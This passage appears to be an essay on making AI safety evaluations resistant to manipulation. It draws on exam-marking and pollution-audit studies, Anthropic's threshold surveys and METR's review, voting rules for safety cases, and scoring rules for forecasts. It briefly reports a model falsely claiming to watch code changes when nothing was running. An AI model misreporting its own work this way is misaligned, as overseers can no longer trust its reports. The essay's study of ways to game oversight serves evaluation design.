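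Marking only the narrow failures twice can raise the pass rate even if all the markers are honest, because it corrects unlucky errors but not lucky ones. Dee and colleagues rejected this explanation because, in maths and science, where teachers could add a single point, the extra scores were almost all at exactly 55 and 65. An AI evaluator that reruns only the safety tests a model narrowly fails would create the same bias as selective re-marking, whatever its intentions.

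Inflation was somewhat lower in maths and science, where multiple-choice questions carried more weight, than in English and social studies. In a 2001 chemistry exam made up entirely of multiple-choice questions, inflation was much lower than in comparable exams but still visible. Objective questions apparently made cheating harder but did not prevent it.

Dee and colleagues think that teachers inflated scores mainly to spare students the consequences of narrowly failing. Money and official pressure don't seem to have been the motive. Teachers inflated 60% of near-miss scores in 2001 and 2002, before two school accountability systems came in, and 42% afterwards. In a randomised trial of school bonuses, schools that could earn a bonus inflated 41% of these scores, and the others 44%. How much a school inflated depended partly on which teachers did the marking. An evaluator with no financial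 stake may similarly want to spare a friendly team whose model falls just short.

An inflated score made a student about 17 percentage points more likely to graduate, but about 10 points less likely to meet the requirements for a more advanced diploma. When teachers stopped inflating scores, most of the students who failed as a result retook the exam, and some did considerably better. Similarly, a developer whose model passes only because its score was rounded up loses a reason to fix it.

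The inflation ended in two steps. Newspapers exposed it in February 2011, and in May the state told schools to stop re-marking exams that fell just short. In June 2012, 164 of the city's high schools joined a pilot in which teachers from other schools marked the exams at central sites. All schools used central marking by June 2013. The estimated share of near-miss scores that teachers raised to 65 was:

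| June exams | Schools in the 2012 pilot | Other schools |
|---|---|---|
| 2010, before the reforms | 73% | 62% |
| 2011, after the ban on re-marking | 17% | 13% |
| 2012, central marking in pilot schools only | 0.4% | 12% |

The 0.4% isn't statistically different from zero, and by June 2013 inflation had disappeared everywhere. The comparison between the two groups in 2012 is strong evidence for central marking, because both had been through the same scandal and ban. The drop in 2011 is harder to interpret, because teachers also knew by then that journalists and officials were looking at their scores. The study also doesn't show what central marking would have done without the ban.

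#### Pollution audits in Gujarat

In the Indian state of Gujarat, heavily polluting factories must submit a yearly environmental audit. Each factory normally chooses and pays its own auditor, as many AI developers do. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues worked with the state regulator to run an experiment on all 473 eligible factories in two industrial regions. They randomly assigned about half the factories to a different audit system for two years and left the rest under the old one.

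The old rules barred auditors from auditing the same factory for more than three years in a row and let the regulator withdraw the licence of any auditor who filed false reports. But factories paid an average of only 24,000 rupees for an audit, while a proper audit of a textile factory, the most common type in the study, cost about 40,000. Some auditors were evidently reporting measurements they hadn't taken.

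The new system had four parts:

1. The researchers assigned an auditor to each factory at random, and the factory had to accept that auditor.
2. A central fund paid auditors a fixed 45,000 rupees for each audit, enough to cover the work and a small profit.
3. Engineers from independent colleges repeated a random 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks. Auditors knew that these back-checks could happen, but not where.
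4. In the second year, pay depended on how closely an auditor's readings matched the back-checks. The more accurate half received 52,500 rupees for each audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000, which kept the average at 45,000.

Near the end of the second year, the researchers also had engineers repeat readings at factories under the old system to compare reported and actual pollution in both groups. The difference was very clear for airborne dust, which has a legal limit of 150 milligrams per cubic metre.

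| Dust readings between 75% and 100% of the limit | Auditors' reports | Back-checks |
|---|---|---|
| Old system | 73% | 19% |
| New system | 39% | 14% |

Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of factories exceeded the dust limit, while the back-checks found that 59% did. The auditors' readings clustered close to the limit. The back-checks did not, as they would have if factories had cut their pollution just enough to comply. Auditors also reported readings just under the limit for some factories whose back-checks were far below it, probably because inventing a plausible number cost less than measuring.

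Across all pollutants, auditors under the old system reported 29% of readings as within the limit when they weren't. The new system cut these false passes by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported higher pollution at the factories where they had been assigned at random and paid centrally, so more honest firms joining the new system can't fully explain the drop.

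The factories responded by cutting their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest factories, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The regulator generally reserved its harshest penalties for extreme violations, so a factory slightly over a limit had little reason to clean up even when its auditor told the truth.

The experiment introduced the four parts together, so it can't show how much each one contributed. Reported pollution rose by about a quarter of a standard deviation when accuracy pay began in the second year, which suggests that the bonus had a separate effect, although this comparison wasn't randomised. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts support one another. With back-checks alone, auditors would still have a reason to be lenient so that factories hired them again. With higher pay alone, auditors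 could simply keep the extra money or return it to the factories. Random assignment alone wouldn't help if the fee were too low to pay for real measurements.

They also warn that two years is a short time, and that the engineers doing the back-checks might eventually collude with the auditors. The scheme cost an estimated $1,300 per factory, including what the factories spent on cutting pollution, which is little compared with the cost of an AI release.

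### Why format alone isn't enough

Most of the false reports in New York and Gujarat disappeared after changes to who chose, paid or checked the person reporting, while the reporting scale and the threshold stayed the same. No quota could have achieved this, because a vote can't correct a test result that somebody has nudged across the threshold.

AI developers could copy much of this. A common fund like the one Koivula and Tlaie propose would replace direct payment. A second team could repeat a random fifth of an auditor's tests. This should be easier than measuring a chimney again, because the developer can keep a copy of the exact model the auditor tested. The auditor must not know in advance which tests the second team will repeat, and the developer must give both teams the same access.

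Random assignment is harder with so few qualified AI evaluators. OpenAI's embedding programme has four, whereas Gujarat had several dozen audit firms. An auditor who must learn a company's systems may also need to stay for more than one assessment. Bunching would be difficult to detect in a few releases a year, though a developer's internal tests might produce enough scores near a threshold to check for it. Meanwhile, the developer can have people score individual answers without seeing the running total, so that they don't know which answer would push the model over the threshold, unlike New York's teachers, who had the charts for converting points into final scores.

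Another approach is to make weak applications unprofitable for the developer. In *An Economic Theory of Statistical Testing* (2016), Aleksey Tetenov considers a regulator that can't see what an applicant knows about its own product but can require a costly trial. Suppose a trial costs a developer $10 million and approval is worth $200 million. If an unsafe model has at most a 5% chance of passing, a developer that knows its model is unsafe can expect to gain no more than the $10 million it spends, so it has no reason to apply. If approval is worth $2 billion, the chance of passing must be at most 0.5%. In *Principal-Agent Hypothesis Testing* (2022), Stephen Bates and his co-authors extended the idea to a choice of contracts that reward stronger evidence more but never let an applicant with a bad product expect a profit. For an AI model worth billions, the cost of testing alone would rarely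 deter a developer, so a regulator would need a very strict test or a large deposit that the developer loses if the model fails. The regulator would also need to know how often unsafe models pass the test, and to prevent the developer from paying for repeated attempts until one succeeds.

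## Anthropic's staff surveys on a capability threshold

In February 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether its new model, Claude Opus 4.6, had crossed a capability threshold. Its tests could no longer settle the question, so it relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) examined the survey's wording and how Anthropic reported the answers. No other AI company's decision about a capability threshold has had such a detailed public review by an outside group.

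### The threshold and the tests

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy then included a threshold called AI R&D-4, which a model crossed if it could fully automate the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. That job includes long projects with unclear instructions, so handling most of its short tasks wasn't enough. For models above the threshold, the policy required a security standard that Anthropic already applied to Opus 4.6. It also required a written case explaining the main risks from a model that pursues the wrong goals and how Anthropic had reduced them.

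Until then, Anthropic had mostly relied on rule-out tests, which are research tasks easier than the job itself. A model that fails them can't do the job, but a model that passes might still be unable to. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 4.6, the model passed most of them. One test was to speed up a piece of low-level code. Anthropic estimates that an expert would need about 40 hours to make the code 300 times faster. Opus 4.6 made it 427 times faster with an experimental scaffold (software that gives a model tools and organises its work) and 190 times faster with the usual one. On a set of small research projects, the model scored 0.612. Had it scored below 0.6, Anthropic would have ruled out that it had reached the threshold.

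### From five to none

Anthropic surveyed 16 members of its technical staff. Earlier surveys had focused on the heaviest users of its models, but this one deliberately included people who maintain infrastructure. The main question was whether Opus 4.6, given better scaffolding and tools, could become a "drop-in replacement" for an entry-level researcher within three months. The least alarming option was "Unlikely within 3 mo (<50% chance)".

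Eleven people chose that answer. Three thought replacement was likely within three months, and two thought it was already possible. Anthropic then contacted those five, but not the other eleven, to clarify their views, because several of the five had given inconsistent answers. Some had said that the model probably couldn't handle a week-long task even with human help, or that it barely sped up their own work. Anthropic later wrote that all five had either been thinking of an easier or different threshold or become more pessimistic on reflection. It reported the result as 0 of 16.

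The system card also gives the original split, but about 170 pages after the summary. The summary states that none of the 16 respondents believed the model could do the job with current or near-future tools. Its next paragraph adds that some respondents thought the model already could with sufficiently powerful tools. Both statements can be true only if those tools could not be built in the near future.

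Anthropic had not set a required number of yes votes in advance, but it expected a model above the threshold to get many, across most or all of Anthropic's research areas. Five yes votes out of 16 might well have fallen short of that, so the follow-up may have changed the reported result more than the decision. Anthropic called the case for ruling out the threshold "more tenuous than for any previous model". It also published a report on the model's sabotage risks, as it had promised to do for any frontier model more capable than Opus 4.5.

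### METR's criticisms

Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report relied on the same survey to argue that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed that argument and rated each problem it found as minor, significant or critical. A significant problem adds meaningful uncertainty but doesn't change the main conclusion. METR found no critical problems, which probably would have changed it.

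METR rated the coarse scale as a significant problem. Someone who saw a 49% chance of replacement had to give the same answer as someone who saw almost no chance, so even 16 honest answers of "unlikely" couldn't show that the chance was very low.

It also doubted that employees can judge how much AI affects their work, especially what a model they have barely used could do with better tools, and rated this concern as significant. The doubt comes from METR's own experiments. In a 2025 trial, experienced programmers took 19% longer on tasks when they could use AI tools, but believed afterwards that the tools had made them about 20% faster. If Anthropic's staff made the same mistake, they would have overrated Opus 4.6, so this criticism doesn't imply that the survey understated the risk.

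METR considered the survey's framing a minor problem. The title was "Opus 4.6 ASL 4 AI R&D Survey", which names the safety level associated with the threshold, and the opening sentence described the survey as one of the main inputs for ruling that level out or in. METR didn't think mentioning the purpose was inappropriate, but thought the title and opening could nudge people towards ruling the level out. The table containing the main question referred to capabilities "that we don't expect to see in the next 3 months", which suggests the expected answer.

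METR also rated the selective follow-up as minor. People may feel more pressure to give a reassuring answer in a conversation than in a survey. METR said it had no reason to think that Anthropic had strongly pressured the five, but it had seen only summaries of the exchanges.

The last minor problem with the survey was its size. If 17% of Anthropic's technical staff believed the model was likely to meet the threshold, a random sample of 16 would still include none of them about one time in twenty. Anthropic's sample also wasn't random. METR recommended describing how much access participants had had to the model and for how long.

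Even a perfect survey would leave two further significant problems. Anthropic used AI research as an early warning for other fields, such as biology, without explicitly arguing that AI research would be automated first. A model could also greatly speed up AI progress without replacing a whole researcher, for example by running every experiment while people chose the research direction.

METR wrote two versions of its review. The first covered the Risk Report as it stood on 27 April 2026, and the second took into account corrections that METR expected Anthropic to make. The first version contains the most serious criticism of how Anthropic reported the survey. METR considered it inaccurate to report that none of the participants believed the model met the threshold, because one of the five people contacted had never directly said that the chance was below 50%. Anthropic told METR that this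 person "was clearly answering something different". METR suggested saying that one participant hadn't directly answered and that the other fifteen put the chance below 50% after follow-up. It also noted that the survey had asked about "modest" improvements to the scaffold. The Risk Report left out that word, which made the result seem slightly stronger than it was.

METR nevertheless agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, mainly because of evidence from outside the Risk Report. METR had tested the model itself, and people had used it for months without any credible report that it had automated a dangerous field of research. With only the evidence in the original report, METR would probably have disagreed. The absence of critical ratings is therefore not an endorsement of the survey.

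Anthropic could have stopped METR from publishing the review. It made no redactions, and it let METR say publicly that a review was under way, so a veto would have been hard to hide. Still, a reviewer who knows that a company has a veto may soften a draft. METR says it wants future agreements to let companies redact sensitive information but not block publication.

### The Mythos Preview survey

Anthropic asked a similar question about its next major model, Claude Mythos Preview. The model's *System Card* (April 2026) reports 18 responses. One person thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer, and four gave it a 50% chance of doing so after three months of work on the scaffold. Anthropic didn't follow up this time, but said it suspected that the numbers would fall after a clarifying conversation, as they had with Opus 4.6.

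That expectation has little support. In the earlier survey, Anthropic had contacted only the people who gave alarming answers, and talking to them could hardly have raised the number of such answers. Still, publishing the first answers alongside its interpretation was an improvement, because readers could disagree with the interpretation.

The share of alarming answers was 5 of 16 (31%) for Opus 4.6 before the follow-up and 5 of 18 (28%) for Mythos Preview, even though Anthropic described the newer model as a striking leap. The groups are too small for this to show that staff saw no improvement. Anthropic also doesn't say whether the same people took part, and the wording differed between the surveys, with "a 50% chance" being a slightly lower bar than "likely".

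The answers also had lower stakes because Anthropic had rewritten its policy. A model would now cross the threshold if it could replace Anthropic's entire research staff at a competitive cost, or dramatically speed up AI progress, for example by doubling its pace. An employee could therefore say yes to the entry-level question without implying that the model had crossed the threshold. Anthropic decided that it hadn't, mainly because its Responsible Scaling Officer, after talking to employees and watching their work, judged that the model wasn't close to replacing researchers, especially senior ones.

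Anthropic added other evidence, some of which also consisted of employees' reports:

- Staff estimated how much more productive the model made them. The average (a geometric mean) was about fourfold. Anthropic calculated that this would less than double overall progress, because research also needs computing power, and that a doubling would take roughly ten times as much uplift.
- An index that combines hundreds of tests showed Anthropic's models improving 1.86 to 4.3 times as fast as before, depending on where the comparison started. Anthropic attributed the gains it could identify to human research, after interviewing the people responsible.
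- Staff had made several early claims that the model had produced a major research result by itself. When Anthropic looked into them, the contributions were real but smaller than they had first seemed, or of a different kind.

The interviews could also be skewed by motive, because researchers asked whether a breakthrough was theirs or the model's have a reason to claim the credit. Anthropic called the interviews its most direct evidence but also the hardest to substantiate publicly, because the details were sensitive. It gave outside reviewers more information. It also acknowledged that checking only claims of success introduces some selection bias, a weakness shared by the Opus 4.6 follow-up.

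### What Anthropic used next

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Opus 4.8 (May 2026) reports no new survey. Opus 4.8 scored between the earlier Opus 4.7 and Mythos Preview on the combined index, so Anthropic carried over its conclusion about Mythos Preview. It also stopped publishing results from the old rule-out tests and instead described mistakes that employees had flagged in a sample of about 5,600 work sessions. In one case, the model repeatedly claimed to be watching for faults in a set of code changes when nothing was running.

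Such examples are easier to check than opinions, but they come from a search for failures. They show that the model sometimes does things a competent researcher wouldn't, without showing how often it does a researcher's job well. A critic who collected only successes could likewise make it look ready to replace people. Publishing the rate of serious failures in a random sample of sessions would avoid both kinds of selection.

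Comparing a model with a more capable one saves work, but any mistake about the stronger model carries over to the assessment of the weaker one. The comparison also requires a stronger model that Anthropic has already assessed. Mythos Preview couldn't serve that purpose for Claude Mythos 5, which Anthropic judged modestly more capable on tests relevant to autonomy. By July, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 could again use such a comparison, because Opus 5 was not more capable overall than Claude Fable 5.

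In the May system card, Anthropic wrote that it expected future assessments to focus on more direct measurements of how much AI speeds up its research and helps its researchers. Such measurements could show gradual change, which a survey question with a cutoff at 50% can't. But Anthropic would still choose what to measure, and it could have reasons to want either a high or a low figure, since a high one may impress investors but alarm regulators. Outsiders could check the figures by repeating the measurements on a random sample of the same work.

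### Strategic answers and honest mistakes

Some features of the Opus 4.6 survey allowed employees to answer strategically. They knew what the survey was for, and they were paid by the company whose product was being assessed. They could choose "unlikely" to make release easier or "already possible" to encourage more caution. Anyone who had heard about the follow-up would also know, next time, that only an alarming answer leads to a conversation with the company.

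With the coarse scale, by contrast, the company lost information even when employees answered sincerely. An employee who privately saw a 45% chance could choose "unlikely" without misreporting, and the company would not learn the 45% estimate.

Other features made honest mistakes likely. Employees had to imagine tools that didn't exist yet, decide what "modest" improvements meant and predict how a model would handle a job it had never done. The contradictory answers suggest that at least some of the five misunderstood the question, so Anthropic had good reason to ask what they meant.

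Anthropic had the same reason to ask the other eleven, some of whom may have imagined a harder threshold than the real one. Suppose that, of 16 people, 4 think the model will probably meet the threshold and 12 don't. One in four of each group misreads the question and gives the opposite answer. Six people then answer "likely", three of them by mistake. If the company clarifies the question only with those six, the count falls to three. If it clarifies with everyone, the count is the correct four. If it clarifies only with the ten who answered "unlikely", the count rises to seven. Clarifying with only one group therefore gives the wrong count even when nobody lies or applies pressure. For this reason, METR's rating of "minor" seems lenient, at least for a survey whose headline was that nobody disagreed.

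The evidence doesn't show that anyone misreported, because there is no public record of what these employees privately believed. The Merrill Lynch analysts, by contrast, had put their real opinions in emails. Five of the 16 employees gave the unwelcome answer despite the framing, which is some evidence that they felt free to do so. Confusion about the question could also explain why employees changed their minds after a conversation. A yes would also have had fewer consequences than the survey's title implied, because Anthropic already applied the required security standard and had promised the sabotage report.

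### A better question

Anthropic could have asked:

> Suppose three months from now your team gives Claude Opus 4.6 all the work of a new entry-level remote researcher for one month, using tools two engineers have built by then. What is the probability (0–100%) that your manager will judge its work at least as good as a typical new hire's?

This version replaces "modest" improvements with a definite amount of work and names a judge. It also leaves out the safety level and what the company expects. Separate questions could cover today's tools and how many hours the respondent has used the model.

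METR suggested either allowing any percentage or adding an option such as "very unlikely" for chances below 1%. The answer options strongly affect the survey's headline result. Suppose that after all clarifications the 16 employees would give these probabilities, in per cent: 1, 2, 5, 5, 10, 10, 15, 20, 30, 30, 40, 40, 40, 45, 45 and 45.

| How the company asks or reports | Headline |
|---|---|
| Lowest answer is "below 50%" | None of the 16 thinks the model will probably meet the threshold |
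| Adds "very unlikely (below 1%)" | None of the 16 thinks it very unlikely |
| Counts answers of at least 10% | 12 of the 16 see at least a one-in-ten chance |
| Reports the middle of the answers | The median estimate is 25% |

All four headlines are true. The first would also be true if all 16 employees put the chance at 0.1%, so a reader couldn't use it to tell a nearly unanimous dismissal from widespread doubt.

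If Anthropic wanted to clarify the answers, it could send everyone the same written questions and publish both rounds of answers without names. Somebody with no part in the release decision should handle the replies. Asking for percentages gives a strategic employee more room to exaggerate. If one employee whose true estimate was 45% reported 100%, the mean would rise from 24% to 27%, while the median would stay at 25%.

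Anthropic could also run the month-long trial that the proposed question describes. Trying it in a few teams would let Anthropic see whose estimates had been close, and would give it a record to use if it ever decided to reward employees for accurate probabilities.

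## Several hazards, one verdict

Anthropic's staff surveys covered one capability, but a release usually depends on several judgements. A company might release a model that can help with cyberattacks if its safeguards reliably stop people from using that ability. A developer can set out such reasoning in a safety case, which is a structured argument for release. It breaks the claim "this model is safe enough" into smaller claims, or premises, and gives evidence for each. Apollo's assessors at OpenAI will similarly judge four separate claims.

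A panel can vote on a safety case in two ways. Under premise-based voting, evaluators vote on each premise, and the verdict follows from the premises that a majority accepts. Under conclusion-based voting, they vote only on whether to release the model. Courts with several judges face the same choice, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Belief Merging and Judgment Aggregation* describes as deciding issue by issue or case by case. The two methods can give opposite verdicts even when everyone reasons correctly and votes sincerely.

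### Three evaluators and two premises

Suppose a company will release a model if at least one of two premises is true: the model lacks a dangerous capability, or its safeguards hold.

| | Lacks the capability | Safeguards hold | Release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | Yes | No | Yes |
| Evaluator 2 | No | Yes | Yes |
| Evaluator 3 | No | No | No |
| Majority | No | No | Yes |

If the panel votes on the premises, it rejects both by two to one, and the company holds the model back. If it votes on the verdict, it approves release by two to one.

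Under premise voting, evaluator 1 can get the release they want by falsely accepting that the safeguards hold. Evaluator 2 sincerely accepts that premise, so it passes by two to one. Evaluator 2 could do the same with the other premise. If the evaluators vote directly on the verdict, neither can gain by lying.

If both of them lie, the panel finds that the model lacks the capability and that the safeguards hold, although two of its three members believe the opposite in each case. In their 2007 paper on strategyproofness, Dietrich and List prove more generally that when evaluators care only about the verdict, those who want release can never do worse by accepting every premise, and those who want a hold can never do worse by rejecting every premise. If they all vote this way, each premise gets as many votes as release would have, so voting on the premises produces the same verdict as voting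 on release directly. The premise votes then add only a list of reasons that the panel may not believe.

Evaluators who care only about getting the premises right have no such incentive. For them, premise voting is strategyproof, because each premise is decided by a separate majority vote. Dietrich and List note that people may care about the premises if the group's findings set precedents. A company could create a similar motive if the safety case for its next model reused the finding that certain safeguards hold.

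The problem reverses when release requires both premises. Suppose one evaluator accepts both premises, another accepts only the first premise, and a third accepts only the second. Each premise passes by two to one, so premise voting releases the model, but a vote on the verdict holds it back by two to one. Now the evaluators who want a hold can gain by falsely rejecting the one premise they believe. Premise voting is at least as strict as a verdict vote when either premise is enough for release, and at least as lenient when release requires both.

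### Why better rules don't remove the conflict

A rule is non-manipulable if no evaluator can move any of the group's judgements towards their own by misreporting. Dietrich and List show that, when evaluators may submit any consistent set of answers, a rule for yes-or-no questions is non-manipulable if and only if it meets two conditions. The group's answer to each question must depend only on the evaluators' answers to that question, and an extra yes must never turn the group's yes into a no. Premise voting breaks the first condition because the verdict depends on votes on other questions, which is what evaluator 1 exploits. Taking a majority vote on every question meets both conditions, but it can produce the result in the bottom row of the table, where the group approves release but rejects every ground for it.

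Their impossibility theorem says that only a dictatorship, in which the group always adopts the same person's answers, satisfies all of these conditions:

1. Evaluators may submit any complete and consistent set of answers.
2. The group's answers are also complete and consistent.
3. The group's answer to each question can be yes or no, depending on the reports.
4. The rule is non-manipulable.

The theorem covers safety cases in which release requires every premise to be true and those in which one true premise is enough. It assumes that the evaluators also vote on the link between premises and verdict, so they may disagree about whether working safeguards would justify release.

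The 2026 paper *Collective intelligence through aggregation* extends the argument to numbers. Dietrich and List first prove that a non-manipulable rule must treat each issue separately and must keep its result when another evaluator switches to it. They then prove that no such rule can accept any consistent reports, always give consistent results, treat evaluators alike and also be neutral between opposing judgements. Neutrality means that if some evaluators can get one set of judgements adopted against the rest, they could also get the opposing set adopted if the two sides swapped views. This impossibility applies when at least three issues are linked so that some set of answers is contradictory but becomes consistent if any one answer is removed, such as rejecting both premises while approving release.

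For example, suppose three evaluators estimate how often people will try to misuse a model and how often they will succeed.

| | Attempts a year | Share that succeed | Successful attempts a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluator 1 | 100 | 10% | 10 |
| Evaluator 2 | 200 | 2% | 4 |
| Evaluator 3 | 300 | 4% | 12 |
| Median | 200 | 4% | 10 |

Each evaluator's figures are consistent, but the medians are not, because the first two multiply to 8 (4% of 200), which differs from the third. A company that tolerates at most 9 successful attempts would release the model if it multiplied the first two medians but hold it back if it used the third. Multiplying also gives Evaluator 1 a reason to misreport, because reporting 250 attempts instead of 100 raises the result from 8 to 10, their own estimate.

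### What an organisation could give up

A company can't prevent awkward combinations of honest opinions, but discussion may make them rarer. Majority votes on all the questions are consistent with each other if the evaluators can line up so that, on each question, everyone who says yes is on one side of everyone who says no. The original three evaluators can't line up this way, but they could, in the order 2, 1, 3, if evaluator 2 accepted both premises. The majority would then accept the first premise, reject the second and approve release without contradiction.

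It could also accept incomplete answers. A vote on the verdict alone does this, because the panel makes no finding on the premises. Another option is to require a large majority for either a yes or a no, and otherwise record no judgement. Dietrich and List give the number of votes m that rules out contradictions on a panel of n:

m > n − n ÷ z,

where z is the size of the largest set of answers that is contradictory only as a whole. With two premises, a verdict and an agreed link between them, z is 3, so a panel of five needs four votes. The company must also decide in advance what to do when the panel reaches no verdict. More testing would be a sensible default.

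One way to give up equal treatment is to let one person answer every question. This gives consistent results, but it has the drawbacks of any dictatorship and is disastrous if that person is captured.

A safety panel has a good reason to abandon neutrality, although Dietrich and List consider it hard to give up. Wrongly releasing a model can be far worse than wrongly holding it back. Suppose all the panel's members agree that release requires both premises to be true. The panel could accept a premise only if all its members do, and approve release only if all its members would. Its answers would then never contradict one another, and no evaluator could move any of them closer to their own view by lying.

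Only unanimity works here. If the quota is four out of five, one evaluator might doubt the first premise and another the second. Both premises would then pass with four votes, but only three evaluators would support release. Unanimity has the drawbacks of any veto, though, and it doesn't help when either premise is enough to justify release, because evaluators may all want release for different reasons.

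### Voting on a safety case

The theorems are about manipulation, so they don't settle which method is more accurate when evaluators are sincere. List points out in *Group knowledge and group rationality* that someone who is fairly good at judging each premise may be poor at recognising when all of them are true. If four necessary premises are all true, an evaluator who judges each one correctly 80% of the time, independently, accepts all four only 41% of the time. Enlarging a panel that votes on the verdict then makes it more likely to hold back a safe model.

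With two premises, five independent evaluators and the same 80% accuracy, sincere majority votes produce these errors:

| Situation | Error | Premise vote | Verdict vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Either premise is enough, neither is true | Release | 11% | 25% |
| Either premise is enough, one is true | Hold | 5% | 3% |
| Both are needed, both are true | Hold | 11% | 25% |
| Both are needed, one is true | Release | 5% | 3% |

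So premise voting prevents many dangerous releases when one premise is enough, but lets through slightly more when both are needed. De Clippel and Eliaz also favour it for its accuracy. In *Premise-Based versus Outcome-Based Information Aggregation*, they show that a group of any finite size pools its information more efficiently by voting on the premises if its members are rational and want the same thing. This result doesn't apply to a panel that includes a captured auditor or a rival developer, because its members don't all want the same thing.

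Outsiders can also check votes on premises. If evaluator 1 falsely accepts that the safeguards hold, a second team can try to break them, and evaluator 1's own test notes may show that the safeguards had already failed. A bare vote for release is much harder to refute. But evaluators may have good reasons for their verdict that the safety case leaves out. For example, METR based its agreement that Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk mainly on evidence outside Anthropic's report. A vote limited to the developer's premises would have missed that evidence.

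Whoever chooses the premises can also influence the result. List describes three experts who judge whether air pollution exceeds a limit, whether exceeding it would raise the risk of disease, and whether the risk is raised. If the first two questions are the premises, the panel finds a raised risk. If the first and third are the premises, the panel finds no raised risk from the same opinions.

A developer could exploit this without anyone casting a false vote. Suppose a safety case has five premises, all necessary, and each of five evaluators doubts a different one. Every premise passes by four to one, so a panel that votes on the premises approves a model that none of its members would release. A developer could create this situation by splitting one doubtful premise into several narrower ones, so that each critic doubts a different one. The panel, not the developer, should therefore have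 the final say on which premises are put to a vote, and should settle the list before anyone votes.

When release requires every premise to hold, a cautious company should decide by a vote on the verdict. In that case, this method is stricter than voting on each premise, so the company will hold back more safe models, but evaluators who care only about the verdict have no reason to lie. The company can still publish each evaluator's answers on the premises. Because those answers don't affect the release decision, nobody can change it by falsifying them, though an evaluator may still do so to look agreeable.

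When one premise is enough to justify release, voting on each premise is stricter than voting directly on release and, if evaluators vote sincerely, much better at stopping dangerous releases. The people who want release then have the incentive to lie, so the company should require test results for every yes vote and have another team repeat some of the tests. If a majority would release the model but rejects every reason for doing so, the company should investigate further before releasing it.

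### Giving each premise to specialists

A company could instead ask biologists to judge only the biological premise and security experts only the safeguards. Evaluator 1 could then no longer cast a false vote on a premise outside their field. Specialists may also be more accurate, though fewer people judge each premise. List calculates that if 50 people are each right 60% of the time, splitting them between two premises gives better results once specialising raises their accuracy above about 64%. Small panels can need a larger improvement. Nine generalists who are each right 70% of the time produce a correct majority 90% of the time, and three specialists would each need to be right about 81% of the time to match that.

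Which evaluator judges which premise can decide the verdict. In the three-evaluator example, if evaluator 1 alone judges the capability and evaluator 2 alone judges the safeguards, the panel accepts both premises and the company releases the model. If they swap, the panel rejects both and the company holds the model back. The developer should therefore have no part in choosing who judges each premise.

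Specialists can still lie about their own premise, with fewer colleagues to outvote them. If one specialist judges each of two premises and either premise is enough to justify release, a single captured specialist can force a release. If both premises are required, that specialist can block a release but can't force one while the other specialist rejects their premise. Safety cases that use lone specialists should therefore require every premise where possible.

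Letting specialists decide the premises in their own field can also produce a verdict that every panel member rejects. Dietrich and List (2007), in *A Liberal Paradox for Judgment Aggregation*, give a climate change example that also applies to a safety case that needs two premises. Suppose the biologists accept the biological premise but doubt the safeguards, while the security experts trust the safeguards but doubt the biological premise. If each group decides its own premise, both premises are accepted and the company releases the model, although every evaluator would hold it back.

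Dietrich and List prove that this conflict can arise whenever issues are linked in this way and at least two people or groups each have the final say on one of them. No rule can produce consistent results for every possible combination of judgements, give each group the final say on its issue and always follow a unanimous view. The conflict disappears if at least one evaluator always adopts the specialists' judgements on issues outside that evaluator's own field. In the example, a biologist who deferred to the security experts would accept both premises and favour release, so the panel would no longer be unanimous.

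Whether to follow the specialists or the unanimous panel depends partly on who is more likely to be right. The biologists may doubt the safeguards only because they are unfamiliar with them. The company could have each group explain its evidence to the other and then ask everyone for a verdict. If everyone would still hold the model back, the company should hold it back, because each group has had a chance to convince the other and has failed.

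## Probability estimates and payment for accuracy

Percentages show how large evaluators think a risk is, which yes-or-no votes and coarse scales like the one in Anthropic's survey don't. A company that collects percentages can also pay evaluators for accuracy once it knows what happened.

### The quadratic rule

A proper scoring rule is a payment formula under which people can't raise their expected payment by reporting anything other than their true probability. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of the field, traces the idea to Brier's work on weather forecasts in 1950. His quadratic rule can be written as a payment of

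b × (1 − (r − y)²),

where r is the reported probability, y is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, and b is the largest possible payment.

Suppose b is $10,000 and an evaluator believes there is a 12% chance of a serious incident within a year of release. Honestly reporting 12% earns the evaluator $9,856 if there is no incident and $2,256 if there is one, or $8,944 on average. Reporting 2% instead earns $9,996 if there is no incident and $396 if there is one, or $8,844 on average.

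The proof takes two steps:

1. If the evaluator believes the probability is p, the expected squared error is p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r². Multiplied out and rearranged, this equals p(1 − p) + (r − p)².
2. The first term doesn't depend on the report, and the second is smallest when r = p.

A report that is off by d therefore costs the evaluator b × d² on average, which is $100 in the example.

Some plausible formulas fail this test. If the company subtracted the plain error instead of its square, the same evaluator would average $7,888 for reporting 12% and $8,800 for reporting 0%. Chen, Kash and colleagues (2014) point out in *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* that a flat fee is technically proper, but it gives evaluators no reason to be accurate. They call a rule strictly proper if only the honest report earns the highest average payment. The proof assumes that evaluators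 care about the average payment and not the risk. An evaluator who wants to avoid risk could report 50%, which guarantees $7,500 under the squared-error formula.

The quadratic rule gives little incentive for accuracy about small probabilities. Someone who believes there is a 1% chance of disaster but reports 0% loses $1 on average. A logarithmic rule, which bases payment on the logarithm of the probability the evaluator gave to the actual outcome, penalizes such errors more. At $10,000 per unit of natural logarithm, reporting 0.1% instead of 1% costs that person $141 on average, compared with 81 cents under the quadratic rule. But if the disaster happened, an evaluator who reported 0.1% would lose about $69,000, and one who reported 0% would face an infinite loss. The company would therefore have to set a minimum permitted report, and evaluators would need enough money to cover their losses.

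### Which safety claims can be scored

A company can score a forecast only if someone can later establish whether it came true. It can score "The company will confirm within a year that someone used this model to break into a network", provided that it looks for such cases and admits to them. It can also score "A second team will get past the safeguards within 40 hours", which can be checked sooner and without releasing the model. However, scoring the second forecast rewards evaluators for predicting the other team's result, which may be wrong. An evaluator who knows that both teams are using the same flawed test would score best by forecasting the flawed result.

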